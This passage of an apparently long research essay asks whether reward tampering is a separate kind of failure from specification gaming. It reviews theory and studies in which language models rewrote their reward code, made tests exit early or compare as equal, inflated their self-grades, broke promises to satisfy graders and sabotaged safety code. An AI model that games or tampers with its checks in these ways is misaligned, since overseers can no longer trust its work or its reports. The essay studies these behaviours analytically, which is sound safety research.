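*Embedded Agency* contains an example in which a new proxy removes nearly all of a regressional failure. The true value $y$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is $y+10$ or $y-10$ with equal probability. Someone who picks the option with the highest proxy value mostly selects for the $+10$. But a proxy value of 10.5 almost certainly means $y=0.5$, because the alternative, $y=20.5$, is extremely unlikely. Ranking options by this corrected estimate removes almost all the noise, but only because the chooser knows how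 the noise behaves.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that requires more knowledge. Suppose the value of the world is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The best outcome has about 3.32 each of $x$ and $y$, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that only measures happiness raises $x$ to about 4.25 and lets $y$ fall to 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25.

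Neth discusses a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020, in which the designer keeps changing the proxy. Each time, the proxy should include the features for which a small change adds the most and the least value for the resources it uses. At $x=4$ and $y=2$, for example, a small increase in happiness takes four times the resources of an equal increase in beauty. Since the two are equally valuable, the optimizer should give up some happiness for beauty. Under certain conditions, this process leads to the best outcome. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure beauty and know how much it contributes to true value, and people use proxies because they often can't do this.

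Replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$ requires no such measurement. A designer can make the change just as easily whether the reward function is perfect or exactly backwards. In the gridworld, the change lowered the intended reward, which is hard to explain if the new objective simply approximates the goal more closely.

The new objective also does not solve Neth's problem. Neth restates a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a model in which every feature uses up resources. In that model, fully optimizing a fixed proxy drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. A current-reward-function agent that counted only happiness would therefore still end up with no beauty.

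The change uses a little information about what the designer wants. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, suspects that remedies for wireheading-style failures in value learning and related areas need at least a partial specification of human values. To make this change, the designer has to know that influencing the reward function isn't part of the agent's job. If the job were to improve its own reward function, the change would remove the agent's reason to do it. But the designer would need far more information to correct the reward function, so the objection that the remedy is only a better proxy is mostly wrong.

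### From a separate remedy to a separate kind

A more damaging objection is that different kinds of failure can share a remedy, and one kind may need several. History-based rewards can remove the incentive for input tampering, but Everitt and colleagues point out that these rewards don't generally prevent reward-function tampering, because the original function can't penalize the agent once another function has replaced it. If needing a separate remedy were enough to make a failure a separate kind, input tampering and reward-function tampering would be different kinds, and tampering would not be a single category.

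Remedies also work on more than one kind of failure. Everitt and colleagues trace nearly all their designs to two techniques, which they expect to be useful far beyond reward tampering. An agent can evaluate the future with the current version of a variable, or base its objective on a hidden variable that it can't influence. MONA prevented both tampering and gaming when either took several steps.

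Whether a remedy is available can also depend on who built the agent. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* compares wireheading with executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who received bonuses for reporting higher earnings and then inflated their earnings statements. It raises the question of whether the two belong in the same category. A designer can rewrite a program's objective so that the program gains nothing by falsifying a report, but a company's owners can't rewrite an executive's motives. If the executive and the program do the same thing, it would be odd to call the program's behavior a separate kind of failure just because it has this remedy.

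The best defence of inferring a separate category from removability is that some remedies work as experiments. Current-reward-function optimization leaves every error in the present reward function unchanged and removes one way the agent could gain. If the incentive to tamper then disappears, it must have depended on that way of gaining and not on those errors alone. Garrabrant's sampling test works the same way. A remedy is therefore good evidence of a separate mechanism if we know exactly what it changed.

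This defence shows that tampering works differently from regressional Goodhart and from errors in a fixed reward function. But the argument also requires tampering to be separate from other causal failures, and the defence gives no reason to think it is.

The comments on Armstrong's later post *Defining AI wireheading* suggest a more modest reason for keeping the category. One reader asked why people should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, since the remedies are the same: a reward function that matches the real goal, or many reward functions that each have diminishing returns. Another replied that different failures might need different remedies. For a designer choosing what to do next, that may be reason enough to name tampering separately, even if it is only a subtype.

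### Who decides what counts as the reward function

Reward-function tampering is defined by which part of the environment counts as the reward function, so it can have a separate structure only under a particular description of the world.

Tampering can't be defined as whatever this remedy prevents, because a designer could apply the remedy to almost any variable. Suppose the designer treated the number of rocks in the goal area as one of the reward settings. The agent would then score every future using the current number of rocks, so it would gain nothing by bringing more. The same remedy would then remove the agent's reason to move rocks, which would be a mistake if moving rocks were the task.

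Armstrong's 2019 post describes an AI that gets its reward when a person presses a button, and that tricks the person into pressing it. If the person is there to test whether the AI behaves well, this is wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the AI has done what they wanted. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the developers' purpose differs. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to some goal.

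If the developers removed the AI's incentive to influence the person who is the source of its reward, they would remove it whether or not the influence was improper. Calling the influence "tampering" therefore adds a judgment that the remedy doesn't depend on.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tried to make the category less dependent on a particular diagram. He says an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal the channel is supposed to measure. For example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure would be wireheading if it built small domes around all the barometers and pumped air into them. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a different kind of failure, because the AI would have changed something as large as the thing it was supposed to change.

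Armstrong accepts that there must be borderline cases, because the domes could grow until they merged into one dome around the planet. A commenter objected that an optimizer might never build medium-sized domes, because no reasonably simple utility function would make them the best choice. If that is right, optimizers' behaviour could fall into clear groups even where the definition has no sharp boundary.

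The stronger reply is that every Goodhart failure depends on interpretation, because somebody has to say what the goal is and what the proxy is. Gordon Seidoh Worley made this general point about Goodhart's law in a comment on Armstrong's 2019 post. If this dependence ruled out tampering as a category, it would also rule out regressional and extremal Goodhart.

A designer also can't choose just any description, because what the agent maximizes is a fact about the system. Suppose a designer protects one settings file by scoring futures with a saved copy of it, but the program that computes the agent's objective also reads a second file. The agent can still gain by editing the second file, whatever the designer's diagram shows.

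## Whether the separation holds in trained models

The designs that remove the incentive to tamper define an agent by a formula, and we can work out from the formula that tampering gains the agent nothing. A language model trained by reinforcement learning need not contain such a formula. Its developers first train it to predict text. They then score many of its answers and adjust its parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward determines these adjustments, but the model doesn't have to represent reward or try to get it.

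### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that a trained agent generally does not pursue reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later work out what the button does, but if training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, the AI has no particular reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for much the same reason.

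Whether a trained agent learns to tamper depends largely on what it tries during training. In the earlier example of useful work and a button that inflates feedback, ordinary approval learning pushed an agent that pressed the button half the time towards pressing it more. If the agent starts out pressing one time in a million, the average push is about 250,000 times weaker, and a run of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no presses. An agent that maximized its feedback would press the button in both cases.

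Agents that come across tampering can learn it very reliably. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents whose reward depended on keeping a quantity near a set level. When tampering was available, all 80 agents in its main comparison tampered. In one setting, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task with tampering available, whereas all 20 solved it without. The optimal policies that the paper worked out for some settings tampered once or twice and still reached the goal, so the trained agents had probably learned a habit of tampering that wasn't the best way to earn reward.

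Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A clear example is an agent that plans with a model of its future reward. Turner also had not analysed reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. Such a model has trained on text about reward and about AI systems that seek it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

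*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats these views as competing predictions about which motivations training favours. A model that pursues reward will do well in training. A model with a long-term goal of its own may do equally well if it seeks high reward in order to be deployed. A model with a mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the reader in conversation, may also do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the group of reward-seekers to include models that pursue other things closely tied to their own selection. A developer can't tell from high reward alone which kind of model training has produced.

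Training doesn't reinforce every kind of tampering either. If a model edits the reward recorded in a log file, but the training program uses another copy of the number, the edit doesn't make the model more likely to tamper again.

### What removing the incentive changes

Removing the incentive to tamper, whether from a planner's objective or from a training procedure, doesn't determine whether a trained model will tamper. A model that was never rewarded for tampering may still do it because it learned something more general from other rewards, and a model may never tamper with its reward function even if the function is unprotected.

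The first premise of the argument from removability is therefore weaker for trained models. A design can remove one source of pressure towards tampering during training, but this determines the model's behaviour only if the model has learned to pursue the objective the designer changed.

Some models respond strongly to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about what a grader rewards, and contrasted this with what users or developers want. In one task, a model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run focused on capabilities, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards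 honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%. Learning to exploit some rewards therefore made the model more responsive to graders in general. But when a model satisfies a grader by breaking a promise, it does not change the grader, so the promise experiment is evidence of reward-seeking, not tampering.

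It is hard to establish whether such a model values reward for its own sake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it is being tested or graded. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about the purpose of its tasks had so many layers that it allowed almost any interpretation. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the metagaming researchers' own finding that successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments. A model can evidently reason a great deal about reward while rarely cheating to get it.

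### Exploiting the training reward and gaming the task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model earns high reward during training through behaviour that its developers would have preferred not to reward. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task given to it in words. An observer can recognize task gaming from behaviour alone, but must know the reward the model trained on to identify misspecified-reward exploitation.

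A model can do either without the other. If a learned reward model overvalues flattery, the model trained on it learns to flatter but need not cheat on any task. Training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat more, even though no flawed reward reinforced the cheating. The essay also mentions the speculation that well-designed rewards teach persistence, which then turns into cheating when an honest solution is out of reach.

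This distinction cuts across the one between tampering and gaming:

| | The model leaves the scoring process intact | The model interferes with the scoring process |
|---|---|---|
| The score is the training reward | it flatters users because the reward model overvalues flattery | it makes the training tests report success without running |
| The score belongs to the task at hand | it fills a haiku with nature words because the user will count them | it overwrites the user's tests |

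The designs that remove incentives to tamper apply to the upper row. When a model works for a user after training, it usually receives no reward and its parameters are not updated. The user's test file was never part of the training objective, so there is no path from that file to the reward that a designer could remove. The user can lock the file, but this only restricts the model's access and does not change its tendencies.

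A better training process may still reduce task gaming indirectly if the model learned to cheat by exploiting its training reward. If the model learned to cheat from documents or cheats out of misplaced persistence, protecting the reward function would not help. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests working on the model's dispositions instead, to make it less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit that a task is too hard.

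The two phenomena are almost the same in a model that pursues reward, because getting a high training reward is then a task on which the model may cheat. The essay said that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had yet observed such a model. The o3 results weaken that claim, though they don't show that reward is o3's main goal.

A model may also focus on the scoring process outside training. In August 2026, the evaluation organization METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

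### Whether learning to game leads to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the best-known experiment on this question, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming. In an early task, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code for its own reward, which it had never been able to change in training.

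The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Denison and colleagues then retrained models not to game the early tasks, which made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that training the models to be harmless didn't eliminate it either.

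This counts against treating tampering as a separate behaviour. Training had never rewarded the model for rewriting its reward function, so a designer had no reinforcement of that act to remove. Perfectly protecting the reward function during training would have produced the same model, because the rewards that led to tampering were for flattery and false checklists. However, the model tampered with its reward function in fewer than 0.2% of trials, and researchers had designed the artificial sequence of tasks to encourage gaming.

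MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One hack made the program exit with a success code before any test could fail. Another changed how the program compares objects, so that the model's answer counted as equal to whatever the test expected.

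Most researchers would call these hacks specification gaming, but a program that exits early gives the reward function false information about whether the code works, which counts as input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. The tests and the model's code run on the same machine and often in the same program, so a model that writes code can already change how its work is measured. In such an environment, a designer would have trouble distinguishing doing the task from influencing the reward process.

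After learning to hack, the model also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to earning reward. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety-research code in 12% of cases, in ways that would make misconduct harder to detect. Further safety training on ordinary conversations helped in some contexts but not others. *The behavioral selection model* cites the result as an example of context-dependent motives, since the model behaved well in chat but remained inclined to hack rewards when it wrote code.

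MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training instructions saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting, and left the reward and the model's access to it unchanged. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A causal influence diagram of the reward process would be the same with or without the line, so it could show that hacking increases reward in both cases, but not that the line reduces misbehaviour elsewhere.

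### Whether tampering responds to its own remedy

If tampering has its own mechanism, cutting the path from the measurement to the reward, with the rest of the task unchanged, should reduce it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the *Selfgrade* condition, a model answered a question, graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the *Honest* condition, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. In the *Control* condition, it gave no grade and received the external score as its reward.

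They first proved that manipulation is the best policy under simple assumptions. Suppose honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per step, while manipulation is always available and always earns 1. Even if an agent works honestly for just one step and then earns the maximum forever, it loses at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

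compared with manipulating from the start. If honest work earns 0.2, one honest step costs 0.8, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$.

The trained models changed in the predicted direction. When Llama summarized news articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus accuracy. On summaries, this was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models overrated their work even when their grades did not affect their reward, but they did so more when grades determined it. Part of the difference may come from lower accuracy in the Selfgrade condition, which also raises the measure.

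This result is the most direct evidence that the separation holds after training, because the two self-grading conditions used the same prompt and differed only in what determined the reward. Reinforcing high grades is enough to produce more of them, so the result doesn't require a model that pursues reward. Models that tampered sometimes still did the task. On arithmetic, Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades.

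Africa and Ting classify wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the model can't control its reward. Their own experiment is close to the border between the two. In the Selfgrade condition, they set the reward to whatever grade the model reported, so the model did not break anything, and one could reasonably call the reward badly specified. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades without being rewarded for it, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

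Another test is whether some models tamper without gaming, or game without tampering. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text and gave them to four models without extra training. In Boat Race, a model can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps, which is gaming. In Tomato Watering, it can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered, which is input tampering. The table gives average observed reward, followed by the hidden score for the intended task:

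| Model | Boat Race | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In Boat Race, Qwen3-Thinking completed laps as intended, but in Tomato Watering its observed reward was twice its hidden score. GPT-5-mini went back and forth in Boat Race and had the largest gap between observed reward and hidden score in Tomato Watering. Qwen3-Instruct did badly in Boat Race but had no such gap in Tomato Watering. A model's behaviour in one environment was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

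Four models in two environments are not much evidence, and some of the scores may reflect misunderstanding. The prompts named neither the goal nor the reward, so a model that used the bucket may not have understood what the bucket did. In a third environment, Qwen3-Thinking walked into an interruption tile because it took the tile for something to collect. Qwen3-Instruct's negative reward in Boat Race also looks more like incompetence than gaming, since its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps.

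Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-Thinking earned only slightly more observed reward by completing laps, so the smaller models had little to gain by replacing the first strategy that worked, and they never tried completing a lap. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train models on Tomato Watering, so their experiment can't show whether a model that has learned to game the boat race is more likely to use the bucket.

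### One tendency and two mechanisms

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies on AI systems escaping human control. They based their judgment of reward hacking on only two of these, the tampering experiment by Denison and colleagues and an experiment in which reasoning models cheated at chess. They rated both "weakly plausible", meaning the evidence supports the concern but has considerable limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability. Their search ended in August 2025, so the rating doesn't cover the later experiments.

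The review calls tampering and specification gaming "related but distinct phenomena", but gives the two studies a single combined rating. A combined rating is reasonable for judging whether models exploit rewards at all, but it doesn't show whether tampering and specification gaming are separate ways of doing so.

Generalization between behaviors suggests that gaming and tampering come from a single tendency. Models that had learned milder gaming sometimes rewrote their reward function, and a model trained to reward-hack became more responsive to graders. But the effects of some remedies suggest two mechanisms. Grade inflation fell when a model's own grade no longer determined its reward, and decoupled approval reduced tampering in the REALab experiment without correcting the supervisor's mistakes. MONA makes the separation less clear, since it prevented both gaming and tampering when they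 took several steps.

These findings are compatible because the same tendency in a model can lead it to raise its score through different mechanisms. A model that has learned to take shortcuts to a high score might exploit a badly written test or edit the test file, depending on which is easier. Protecting the file would prevent the edit but wouldn't fix the test. Training the model to be less inclined to cheat could reduce both, as when retraining on the early tasks made reward tampering rarer.

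For trained models, the argument from removability can therefore support the claim that gaming and tampering are separate routes to reward, but not that they come from separate dispositions. Researchers could test for separate dispositions by training one group of models where only gaming earns reward and another where only tampering does, then giving every model the opportunity to do either. The dispositions would be largely separate if each group mostly repeated what it had learned, but a single tendency would be the better explanation if both groups used whichever route was easier.
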